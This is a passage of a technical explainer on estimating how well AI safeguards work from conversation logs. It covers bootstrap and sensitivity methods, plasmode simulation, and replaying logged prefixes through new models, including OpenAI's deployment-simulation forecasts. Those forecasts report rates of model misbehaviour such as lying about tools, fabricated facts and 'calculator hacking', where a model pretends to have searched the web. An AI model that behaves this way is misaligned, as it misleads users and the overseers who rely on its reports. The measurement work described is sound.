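This method is poorly suited to a crisis banner with a 99.9% rule. Ma and Wang caution that the correction can be unreliable when many observations have propensities bunched at or very near zero, and all the high-risk conversations in the example have a 0.1% chance of going without a banner. Subsampling alone does not help either, because about 40% of subsamples of 8,700 rows would contain no unprotected high-risk conversation. The method is better suited to a service whose chance of showing a banner rises smoothly with a risk score.

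The m-out-of-n bootstrap is a closely related method that draws m rows with replacement. Heiler and Kazak (2021) show in *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification* that the ordinary bootstrap also fails for doubly robust estimators when there are many extreme propensities. They propose an m-out-of-n bootstrap that adapts to the severity of the problem, includes a procedure for choosing m, and requires no trimming. In their simulations, it compared favourably with conventional methods. Karapakula points out that their method still requires a limit on how often extreme weighted outcomes occur.

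Some safeguards affect outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as how long a user stays away after a block. Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Estimating Quantile Treatments Without Strict Overlap*, estimate effects on the median and other quantiles of such outcomes. They keep every row but raise any propensity below a threshold b up to b, which caps the weights at 1/b. They use regression and bootstrapping to produce nearly unbiased estimates at a range of thresholds, then pick the threshold with the smallest expected squared error. They also use the bootstrap to measure the estimator's uncertainty.

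An analyst can also test whether special methods are needed. *Testing Limited Overlap* provides a test whose null hypothesis is that the average inverse propensity is infinite. Rejecting it suggests that ordinary weighting and normal-based intervals should work.

### Allowing for hidden confounding

All the intervals so far assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the banner and the harm. Sensitivity analysis relaxes this by asking how far the results could move if something were missing. A common version compares the propensity e(x), based on the logged context, with the true propensity e*(x, u), which also depends on an unlogged factor u:

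$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e^*(x,u)\,/\,(1 - e^*(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1 - e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2, someone with a logged propensity of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, could have true odds between 2:1 and 8:1, which means a true propensity between 0.67 and 0.89.

In the running example, 800 of the 1,200 high-risk conversations that ended in harm had a banner (67%), compared with 7,200 of the 8,800 that ended without harm (82%). The numbers would be the same if the banner had no effect and the classifier recognised people who will come to harm less often because they only hint at their intentions. This explanation requires a Λ of only 2. If software had assigned the banner at random with a known probability, Λ would be 1, which would rule this explanation out.

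Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, extend this approach to logs that also have poor overlap. They let the limit Λ fail for a share δ of people, whose true propensities can take any value, including 0 or 1. This could describe a service where staff always turn the banner on for certain accounts without recording why.

For each resample, Cui and Li refit the propensity model and then find which of the true propensities allowed by Λ and δ give the smallest and largest effects. The protected and unprotected groups must also match on chosen features of the logged context after weighting, which rules out some of these propensities. This requirement adds more equations than there are unknowns, so the method loosens the limits slightly to ensure that a solution exists. The interval runs from a low percentile of the smallest effects to a high percentile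 of the largest.

The analyst has to choose Λ and δ because they can't be estimated from the log. Cui and Li recommend trying many values to see how much hidden confounding it would take to erase the apparent benefit. They also estimate the overlap-weighted effect instead of the ATE, since people who were certain to get the banner, or certain not to, provide no information about its effect.

The standard bootstrap is not always valid for this kind of analysis. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) develops a special bootstrap for related bounds, which may not change smoothly with the data. It also gives a condition on the propensities and the context under which the standard bootstrap is enough.

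### Bootstrapping the matching method

The bootstrap can also help evaluate safeguards that learn as they run, such as a filter that adapts to new slang. If the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random from K options, the matching method described earlier leaves an algorithm only about T/K of the log's T events to learn from. In *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, Nicol, Mary and Preux compensate by drawing K × T events from the log with replacement before matching, so that the algorithm sees about T. They repeat this many times, using the average result as the estimate and the spread to measure its reliability.

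Each event appears about K times in the enlarged log, so an algorithm could do well by memorising events. To prevent this, Nicol, Mary and Preux add a little random noise to each context, with less noise for larger logs. In a simulation with ten news stories, this gave much more accurate estimates than plain matching for an algorithm that learns from context. The method also did better on data from Yahoo's front page. They divided that log into about 630 periods, each with a fixed set of stories, because the method assumes that nothing changes within the period it resamples.

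The paper's proof covers policies that have stopped learning, and it gives no general guarantee for those still learning. The paper also notes that the method does not work for a deterministic policy, such as always showing a banner above a given risk score. Such a rule matches the same logged events every time, so the extra copies add nothing. For any fixed policy, the spread also understates the error of the estimate. The method draws about T matched events from only T/K distinct ones, which makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √K, or about 1.4 for a banner that is either on or off.

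## Plasmode simulation, which tests the estimators on real conversations with a known effect

Different estimators can disagree about the same log, and a bootstrap interval can miss the true effect without any sign that it has. The log cannot be used to check them because it does not contain the true effect. In a plasmode simulation, the analyst keeps the real contexts and generates new outcomes for them using a rule that sets the effect, so the estimates can be compared with a known value. This tests only the estimators. If the rule makes the banner halve harm, a good estimator will give an estimate close to half, even if the real banner is useless.

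### From gene experiments to medical records

The term "plasmode" comes from a 1967 monograph on factor analysis, in which Cattell and Jaspers defined it as "a set of numerical values fitting a mathematico-theoretical model". The numbers could come from a computer or from a physical system known to obey the model. Later researchers narrowed the term to mean real datasets in which part of the truth is known.

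Gadbury, Xiang and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets*, built such datasets from experiments that measured the activity of 31,042 genes in rats. They randomly split only the control rats into two groups, so no gene truly differed between the groups. Then they added effects of realistic size to a known share of the genes, between 5% and 20%, and used 15 statistical methods to estimate the share of unaffected genes. In one of their two datasets, most of the methods overestimated that share when it was 80% and underestimated it when it was 90%.

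An analyst could do something similar with a chat log by taking only conversations without a banner, repeatedly labelling a random half of them "banner", and counting how often a 95% interval for the banner's effect wrongly excludes zero.

The version of plasmode simulation that matters most for safeguards comes from research on medicines. Franklin, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2014), in *Plasmode simulation for the evaluation of pharmacoepidemiologic methods in complex healthcare databases*, were concerned that confounding adjustments that worked in small, simple studies might not work in large insurance databases. They sampled real patients, kept the treatment each had received, and generated new outcomes from a model. The tests described below also use health records or invented data, and the chat-log examples illustrate how the method would apply to conversations.

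### Two ways to simulate a log

*A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies*, by the biostatistician Pamela Shaw and colleagues, names and compares the two variants mentioned earlier:

- **Sample Treatment** keeps each context's recorded safeguard and simulates only the outcome.
- **Generate Treatment** simulates both the safeguard and the outcome.

Researchers use both approaches. *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* draws people's characteristics from a national health survey together with the exposure, which is whether they were obese. *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting* draws only the characteristics of hospital patients and generates both the exposure and the outcome.

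Sample Treatment breaks positivity, although it looks more realistic because less of the data is made up. Suppose the service showed a banner with probability 0.8 to a user who wrote a particular message, and she happened to get it. Every time the analyst draws her context, the banner comes with it, so her propensity in the simulated data is 1. If she had missed the banner, it would be 0. When each context is unique, every propensity in the simulation is 0 or 1, even though the real service could have shown or withheld the banner for any user.

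### Where the bias comes from

Suppose an analyst wants the harm rate with the banner everywhere. Let Q(X) be the harm rate with the banner in context X under the analyst's rule, and let g(X) be the service's known propensity. The true answer in the simulation is the average of Q over the n logged contexts:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(X_i)$$

Inverse probability weighting uses only the rows with a banner and divides each outcome by g. Under Sample Treatment, a row drawn from context i has a banner only if the original row did. With unlimited simulated data, the weighted estimate therefore settles at

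$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i\,Q(X_i)}{g(X_i)}$$

Subtracting the true answer gives the bias:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(X_i)\,\bigl(A_i - g(X_i)\bigr)}{g(X_i)}$$

In one example, four high-risk conversations all got the banner, with g = 0.8 and Q = 0.10, so the true answer is 0.10. Weighting returns 0.10 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, however many times the analyst repeats the simulation, because every draw has the banner. Under Generate Treatment, only 80% of the draws get the banner, so weighting returns 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

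The estimator is working correctly here. With a propensity of 0.8, all four conversations get the banner 41% of the time, and the high and low estimates would cancel out across many real logs. Sample Treatment repeats one log's chance imbalance in every simulated dataset, so the resulting error looks systematic.

A larger log reduces the bias, but not relative to the standard error. B is an average of n terms that each have expectation zero, so its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the standard error. With 100 times as many conversations, both are ten times smaller, and the bias takes up the same fraction of the interval.

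How large that fraction is depends on the outcome. If every context had the same Q and g, the typical bias divided by the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-g)}{1-gQ}}$$

For Q = 0.10 and g = 0.8 this is 0.15, which would barely affect an interval's coverage. For Q = 0.9 it is 0.80, and a 95% interval would contain the true value only about 87% of the time. The bias therefore matters most when the context nearly determines the outcome, because the outcomes then have little random variation and the bias is large by comparison.

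A doubly robust estimator avoids the bias if its outcome model is correct, because it weights only the model's errors, which average zero whether or not the row had a banner. If the outcome model is wrong, its error replaces Q in the formula for B, and some bias returns.

### How much it mattered in tests

Shaw and colleagues ran each test 100,000 times under both designs. They used correctly specified models throughout, so any failure would come from the simulation design. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true effect. The doubly robust estimator is targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which uses the propensities to adjust an outcome model's predictions.

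| Data | Estimator | Sample Treatment | Generate Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 5% outcome, n = 10,000 | Weighting | 9.4% | −0.05% |
| | Doubly robust | −0.001% | −0.05% |
| Invented, randomised, yes-or-no outcome, n = 1,000 | Raw comparison | 3.7% | −0.02% |
| Invented, randomised, continuous outcome, n = 1,000 | Raw comparison | 10.7% | −0.1% |
| Health records, 5% outcome, n = 10,000 | Weighting | 1.2% | −0.2% |
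| | Doubly robust | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Health records, 15% outcome, n = 10,000 | Weighting | −0.3% | −0.005% |
| | Doubly robust | −0.07% | 0.03% |

In the first test, the bias of weighting under Sample Treatment was 0.75 standard errors, enough to cut the coverage of a 95% interval to about 88%. Matching on the propensity did almost as badly, with a bias of 8.5%. An analyst who used this design to choose a method would wrongly reject weighting and matching in favour of the doubly robust estimator.

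The most surprising results came from the randomised tests. When software assigns a treatment by coin flip, the raw difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate, but under Sample Treatment it appeared to be off by 3.7% or 10.7%. Any one randomised dataset has some chance imbalance, such as slightly sicker people in one group, and Sample Treatment copies that imbalance into every simulated dataset. Regression on the patients' characteristics removed the apparent bias. A service that tested its A/B test analysis this way could conclude that a sound analysis was faulty.

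The health-record test used people at Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, who were starting antidepressants or psychotherapy for depression. The outcome was self-harm or hospitalisation within five years. The design made much less difference here. Under either design, intervals from weighting, matching and the doubly robust estimator contained the true effect between 94.8% and 95.3% of the time. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the complex regression models and the small number of events may explain this. Another possible reason, based on the ratio above, is that individual outcomes were harder to predict in the health records than in the invented data with a 5% outcome, where a few people were almost certain to have the outcome and most were almost certain not to. Harm in a chat log is probably also hard to predict, so for simple estimators the choice of design may matter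 less than we would expect from the 9.4%.

Generating the treatment did not make the health data noticeably less realistic either. The treatment's correlation with each patient characteristic was almost the same under both designs.

None of this affects the ordinary bootstrap, which also draws each context together with its recorded safeguard. The difference is in what the analyst compares the results with. A plasmode test compares the simulated estimates with the true effect ψ, so the error includes B:

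$$\hat\theta^* - \psi = (\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta_{\text{log}}) + B$$

Here θ̂* is the estimate from a resampled dataset, and θ̂_log is what the same estimator would return with unlimited draws from the log. A bootstrap standard error uses only the bracketed term, which measures how far the resampled estimates scatter around θ̂_log. Resampling complete rows is therefore still a valid way to calculate a standard error for weighting.

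### Detailed contexts and flexible models

The damage depends on how finely the analyst describes each context. In the running example, 8,000 of the 10,000 high-risk conversations have a banner. If the log records only a risk label, drawing rows from it gives high-risk conversations a propensity of 0.8 in the simulation too, and positivity holds. If the context is the full text, no two conversations are alike, so every propensity in the simulation is 0 or 1. *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (Karim, 2026) proves this general pattern and shows that it is most harmful to flexible machine-learning estimators, the ones an analyst would want for text.

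The test used records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. Karim drew patients with their 50 recorded characteristics, simulated deaths, and estimated the catheter's effect 1,000 times under each design. Some estimators used simple logistic regression, and others combined learning algorithms, including random forests. Under Generate Treatment, Karim also kept every propensity between 0.05 and 0.95.

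| Estimator | Interval coverage, Sample Treatment | Interval coverage, Generate Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, logistic regression | 96% | 95% |
| Direct method, logistic regression | 95% | 96% |
| Doubly robust (augmented weighting), machine learning | 58% | 94% |
| Doubly robust (TMLE), machine learning | 29% | 94% |

A flexible algorithm can detect that each patient's combination of characteristics always comes with the same treatment, and then estimates propensities close to 0 or 1. Logistic regression is too rigid to detect this, so its good coverage in the left-hand column is no evidence that the simulation is sound. When Karim merged the patients into six broad groups, the machine-learning TMLE's coverage rose from 29% to 95%.

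Part of the failure came from fitting the algorithms on the same rows used for the final estimate. In a run of 500 repetitions, fitting them on separate rows raised coverage from 31% to 50% for TMLE and from 59% to 80% for augmented weighting. Neither came near 95%, so splitting the data does not make Sample Treatment safe for these estimators.

Limiting the propensities to between 0.05 and 0.95 made the simulated problem easier than the real one in the hospital data, where the lowest estimated propensity was 0.003. That is reasonable for finding out whether an estimator works under good conditions. But if a service shows its banner in 99.9% of high-risk conversations, a simulation that caps this at 95% has more overlap than the service's real log. An analyst should also run the test with the real propensities, to see how well an estimator performs with limited overlap.

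### A recipe for a chat log

To test estimators for a banner, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 contexts from the log with replacement, keeping everything the estimators will adjust for and discarding the recorded banner and outcome. If people have several conversations each, draw whole users.
2. Give each context a banner with its logged propensity, or with an estimate from a propensity model if the service did not save the probabilities.
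3. Generate harm from a model fitted to the log, with a chosen effect for the banner, and adjust the model so that the overall harm rate is realistic.
4. Calculate the true effect by averaging, over all the log's contexts, the model's harm rate with the banner minus its harm rate without.
5. Apply every estimator to the simulated data and calculate its interval.
6. Repeat steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 about 1,000 times, keeping the fitted models fixed, and record each estimator's average error and interval coverage.

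Suppose the rule uses the running example's harm rates, so that the true effect is a fall of 1.45 percentage points. The raw comparison would show a rise of about 3.5 points on average, and its interval would almost never contain the true effect. Weighting by the logged propensities would show a fall of 1.45 points on average, and its interval would contain the true effect about 95% of the time.

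The test is more informative when the analyst varies the rule for showing banners. If high-risk conversations have a 99.9% chance of a banner, about 13.5% of the simulated logs will contain no harm among the high-risk conversations without a banner. In those logs the bootstrap interval is narrow and misses the true effect, so its coverage is at most about 86%. The analyst would see this low coverage before trusting an interval from the real log.

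Step 4 is easy to get wrong because analysts often set the effect as a coefficient in a logistic regression, which is a log odds ratio. In the hospital data, a coefficient of 0.69 (an odds ratio of 2) corresponded to a difference of 0.13 in the risk of death. Anyone who compared estimates of the risk difference with 0.69 instead of 0.13 would find a large bias that did not exist.

### Checking the simulated data

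Faulty software can undermine the test without producing any error message. Karim (2026), in *When bad adjustment looks good*, examined Plasmode 0.1.0, a package for the statistical language R. The package's online repository archived it in 2021, but researchers have continued to publish work that uses it. In the mode for generating treatments, the package sorts one copy of the data and not another, so nearly everyone receives a treatment probability calculated for somebody else. (Karim did not establish how many published studies used this mode.)

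In an invented dataset of 4,000 people, this erased almost all the confounding. The raw comparison was off by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 30 points after Karim corrected the sorting. Before the correction, methods that deliberately left out half of the confounders looked as good as correct ones, so a team could have approved an adjustment that does not work. After it, the incomplete methods were off by 10 to 11 points and the correct ones by less than one point.

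The package also generated outcomes from each person's original treatment and then returned the newly simulated treatment to the analyst. A chosen odds ratio of 2 therefore had almost no effect on the treatment in the final dataset. Karim's recommended checks translate readily to a chat log:

- Apply the propensity model fitted to the real log to the simulated data. It should predict who has a banner about as well as it does in the real log.
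- Regress simulated harm on both the simulated banner and the original one. The chosen effect should appear on the simulated banner.
- Recalculate the true effect from the outcome model instead of accepting the number that the software prints.
- Compare the shares of conversations with banners and with harm to the shares requested.
- Shuffle the rows of the log and run the simulation again. The average results should hardly change.

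At least one run should give the banner a nonzero effect, because two of the package's four faults did not show up in the results when the effect was set to zero.

### Choices that decide how realistic the test is

Drawing real contexts preserves relationships that nobody would think to program, such as the way a user's language, the time of day and the risk score vary together. But *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, a guide by the biostatistician Nicholas Schreck and colleagues, cautions that researchers often assume the resulting data are realistic without checking. If the log covers only adults in one country, every simulated dataset will too, and any coincidental correlation in the log will also carry over.

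Researchers also rarely justify the number of rows they draw. Schreck and colleagues found that studies using the same dataset of 49,653 patients had drawn samples of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000. They recommend drawing fewer rows than the dataset contains, with replacement, and choosing the number with an algorithm that searches for stable results. They also advise checking that the conclusions stabilize as the number of simulated datasets grows. In their example with gene data, 300 simulated datasets were enough.

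*Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (Stolte and colleagues) instead favours drawing a small proportion of the rows without replacement. It measured how well a simulation predicts the error of ordinary linear regression, so the advice may not apply to weighted estimates of rare harms. A sample of 1,000 conversations from the running example would contain only about 20 cases of harm. To test whether an interval works for a log of 100,000 conversations, an analyst needs simulated logs of that size, but drawing all the rows without replacement would give the same contexts every time. Drawing with replacement seems better here, as long as the analyst generates new banners and outcomes.

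Stolte and colleagues also found that a fully invented dataset can be a better basis for a simulation than real data if its assumptions are close enough to the truth. An invented dataset could be useful for a new safeguard with only a few hundred logged conversations, which may not include the rare contexts that matter most.

The rule for generating outcomes probably matters more than any of these choices, because it can favour one estimator over another. Karim compared estimators under Generate Treatment when a simple outcome model was correct and when it was not. With the correct model, the direct method had a typical error of 0.013, compared with 0.018 for augmented weighting and 0.016 for TMLE. When the true outcomes followed a more complicated pattern, the direct method's error rose to 0.028, compared with 0.019 for augmented weighting and 0.015 for TMLE. The direct method went from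 most to least accurate even though overlap was good in both cases.

This can mislead an analyst whose log has no unprotected high-risk conversations. As in the earlier example, such a log is equally consistent with a rule that halves harm everywhere and one that subtracts half a percentage point. A model that assumes halving will pass the test under the first rule, but under the second it will estimate a fall of 1.45 points when the true fall is 0.5. An analyst who tries only the first rule will gain confidence in an answer that comes entirely from the model's assumption.

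The simulation also removes unmeasured confounding, because the analyst generates banners and harm from recorded contexts. An estimator can therefore pass every test and still fail on the real log if the classifier missed people who only hinted at their intentions. To see how much error this could cause, the analyst can generate banners and harm using a recorded feature, such as the risk score, and then omit that feature from the estimator's inputs.

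Karim argues that plasmode tests can rule estimators out but cannot show that one is safe to use. If an estimator fails on simulated data that meet its assumptions, its supposed guarantee is false, however unrealistic the data are. If it passes, the analyst still has to assume that the real log is no harder than the simulated one. A failure under Sample Treatment with unique contexts does not count against a weighting estimator, because the simulation violates positivity, which the estimator's guarantee requires.

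### Safeguards that act at several turns

The simulation is harder when a banner can appear more than once in a conversation. Suppose a banner at the second turn calms the user and lowers the risk score at the third. The lower score makes another banner less likely and also predicts less harm. If the analyst redraws the banners but keeps the recorded scores, the scores don't respond to the new banners, and the simulation omits the part of the effect that occurs through them.

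Souli, Trudel and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios*, deal with this by drawing only the first context from real data. In a chat log, their method would work like this:

1. Fit a model for the context at each later turn, given the earlier contexts and banners.
2. Fit a model for whether a banner appears at each turn, given everything before it.
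3. Fit a model for harm at the end, given the whole conversation.
4. Draw a real first context, then simulate the first banner, the second context, the second banner and so on until the final outcome.

To find the true effect, the analyst runs the simulation again with the banners fixed in advance, for example at every turn or at none, and compares the harm rates. A three-turn conversation has eight possible banner patterns, and a ten-turn conversation has 1,024.

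Souli and colleagues tested their method on 1,576 office workers in Québec. The treatment was stress at work, measured three times over five years, and the outcome was blood pressure. They compared workers who were never stressed with four other groups and simulated 1,000 datasets in two ways. When they generated the data with ordinary regression models, the 95% intervals from all the methods had coverage between 90% and 96%. When they used random forests, which can reproduce more complicated relationships, coverage was much worse:

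| Method | Stressed on and off | Stress stopped | Stress began later | Stressed at all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 94% | 91% | 93% | 71% |
| Direct method, applied step by step | 73% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Doubly robust (TMLE) | 93% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Regression on first context only | 70% | 74% | 80% | 67% |
| Regression on all contexts | 71% | 69% | 93% | 65% |

The two ordinary regressions did worst overall, as theory predicts. Leaving later contexts out of a regression leaves confounding in place, but adjusting for them removes the part of the effect that works through them. In a chat log, for example, adjusting for the third turn's risk score would leave out the benefit of having calmed the user.

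No method was reliable for all four groups. But an analyst who had used only the regression simulation would have thought nearly every method adequate. Random forests are not necessarily closer to reality, but they make the simulated data less likely to happen to suit the estimators being tested.

For chat logs, simulating the full text of each user's next message would be difficult. An analyst could instead simulate a risk score and a few other features at each turn, but this would lose any other information in the text. Models would then generate most of each simulated conversation, and simulated users' reactions to a banner would be only as realistic as the log's evidence about real users' reactions allows.

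Overlap also shrinks quickly as turns accumulate. If a high-risk user has an 80% chance of seeing a banner at each of ten turns, the chance of seeing none in the whole conversation is about one in ten million, so even a very large log would almost never contain such a conversation. Estimates for a smaller policy change are much more stable. If the new policy raises the chance at each turn from 80% to 90%, the effective sample size after weighting is about 55% of the number of those conversations.

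## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

Reweighting fails when the safeguard is a retrained model, because the log contains hardly any of the replies the new model would write. Replay avoids this problem by having the new model answer the logged prefixes, so that a grader can label its replies.

### What replay assumes instead of overlap

In a replay, the evaluator chooses which model answers each prefix. The old and new models can both answer every prefix, so positivity holds for the replies by design, and both models receive identical contexts. The method needs no propensities. This is why fresh responses did so much better than weighting in Landesberg and Narayan's comparison.

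Let h be a prefix, P_old(h) its share of the old model's traffic, and f_replay(h) the chance that the grader flags the new model's reply when the evaluator generates it offline. Replay estimates

$$r_{\text{replay}} = \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h)\, f_{\text{replay}}(h)$$

while the rate after release will be

$$r_{\text{live}} = \sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\, f_{\text{live}}(h)$$

The two rates agree if users bring the new model the same mix of prefixes as they brought the old one, and if the model behaves the same offline as in the live service, with the same system prompt, settings and tools. Both rates are computed from the grader's flags, so both leave out any kind of harm the grader misses.

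Suppose 10% of prefixes are high-risk, and the new model gives an unsafe reply to 1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Replay then estimates an overall unsafe-reply rate of 0.19%. If the high-risk share rises to 15% after launch, the actual rate will be 0.235%. Replaying more prefixes would not have revealed this increase. An evaluator who expects such a shift can reweight the replayed prefixes to match the expected mix, as long as the log contains some high-risk ones.

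To estimate the new model's effect, the evaluator also needs a rate for the old model. Replaying the old model on the same prefixes is usually better than using its rate from the log. For example, if the offline environment lacks a search tool, and this halves the observed rate of some misbehaviour in both models, the ratio between the two replayed rates is still correct. Comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's logged rate would show a drop by half even if both models misbehaved equally often.

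### Changed prompts and classifiers

The same design works for other safeguards that act on text. To test a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation), the evaluator keeps the model, changes the prompt and regenerates the replies. Testing a new classifier is simpler, because the evaluator only has to run it on the logged messages and compare its decisions with the old classifier's.

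OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer is a second model that can block certain risky commands. OpenAI added instructions to the reviewer's policy to adapt it for "dots", a line of always-on agents, then replayed 5,000 real requests from employees' agents to measure how many it would deny. Denials on ordinary traffic show how much the reviewer would interfere with normal work, but not how many bad actions it would catch. To measure that, OpenAI edited real sessions so that an action became disallowed, creating 30 synthetic cases for each of six kinds of risk.

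Replaying a crisis classifier would similarly show which conversations would get a banner, but not the banner's effect on users.

### How Deployment Simulation works

The most thorough published test of replay is Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
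2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

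The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before answering. The four releases allowed three forecasts, each from one model to the next.

The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding sessions and conversations with attachments. The rates may therefore not hold for excluded conversations, such as a temporary chat that someone opens to discuss something sensitive.

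GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final reply, checking it for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. For each case, the researchers checked whether the method had correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

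| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| 13 in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 | 7 |
| Of those 13, the four for GPT-5.4 | 4 | 2 |

The study's most prominent result is the 12 out of 13, or 92%. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts for earlier models, although Williams and colleagues' forum post announcing the work presents the result as a finding about GPT-5.4.

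The five-case advantage among large changes comes from only two categories, extremism (three cases) and violent wrongdoing (two). On extremism, the challenging prompts always produced a tie, which counts as a miss, because no model gave an unsafe reply to them. This is a weakness of using a small set of test prompts, but it is little evidence of how the methods compare when both give an answer.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5-fold, so 92% is not the chance that a given forecast is right. A more useful measure is how often the simulation was right when it predicted a large change. By the rates in the paper, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. In one of those 10, it predicted that unsafe self-harm replies would fall more than fivefold from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but they fell by about a tenth.

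### Forecasting the rate itself

A simulation also forecasts how common each misbehaviour will be. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
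| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple. It missed a rise of similar size in replies that encourage users to depend on the chatbot, which matters more for people in distress.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any method that identifies the common categories will do well on this measure, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gave about 0.87, and a median error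 that was also close to 1.5-fold.

Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally. If a method forecasts a rate p and the grader flags K of N replies, its score is

$$L = -\left[\frac{K}{N}\log p + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and predicting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. For each category, they subtracted the score for assuming no change from the simulation's score, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible sign combinations that would give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one.

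The simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Three categories largely decided the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted against the simulation, and lying about tools counted for it. All 11 kinds of disallowed content together hardly affected the total. A team that mainly cares about self-harm should look at that category directly instead of relying on the overall test.

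The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when little has changed. But grouping categories by how much they changed also favours the simulation in the first group, where a forecast of no change is bound to do badly.

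### What the team registered, and when

The team publicly registered its forecasts and tests before it looked at GPT-5.4's real traffic. It then revised the forecasts once, and corrected two errors after seeing the results.

| Stage | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the results | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
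| Final, with errors corrected | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The April revision made the simulated environment more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind.

One of the errors was in the code that turned results on challenging prompts into rate forecasts, and fixing it improved that method's results. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections made the simulation look worse against these methods, so there is no sign that the team was trying to favour it.

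Even so, Williams and colleagues do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory. A confirmatory test requires fixing the analysis before seeing the outcomes, but the inputs changed afterwards. Only the March forecasts existed before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

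To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran an extra replay after the release. In their notation, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 writes the replies and GPT-5.2's conversations supply the prefixes. That was the forecast. The extra replay was 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The total error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

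The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the prefixes, and the second measures the effect of changing only the environment, because it compares GPT-5.4 offline with GPT-5.4 in the live product. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

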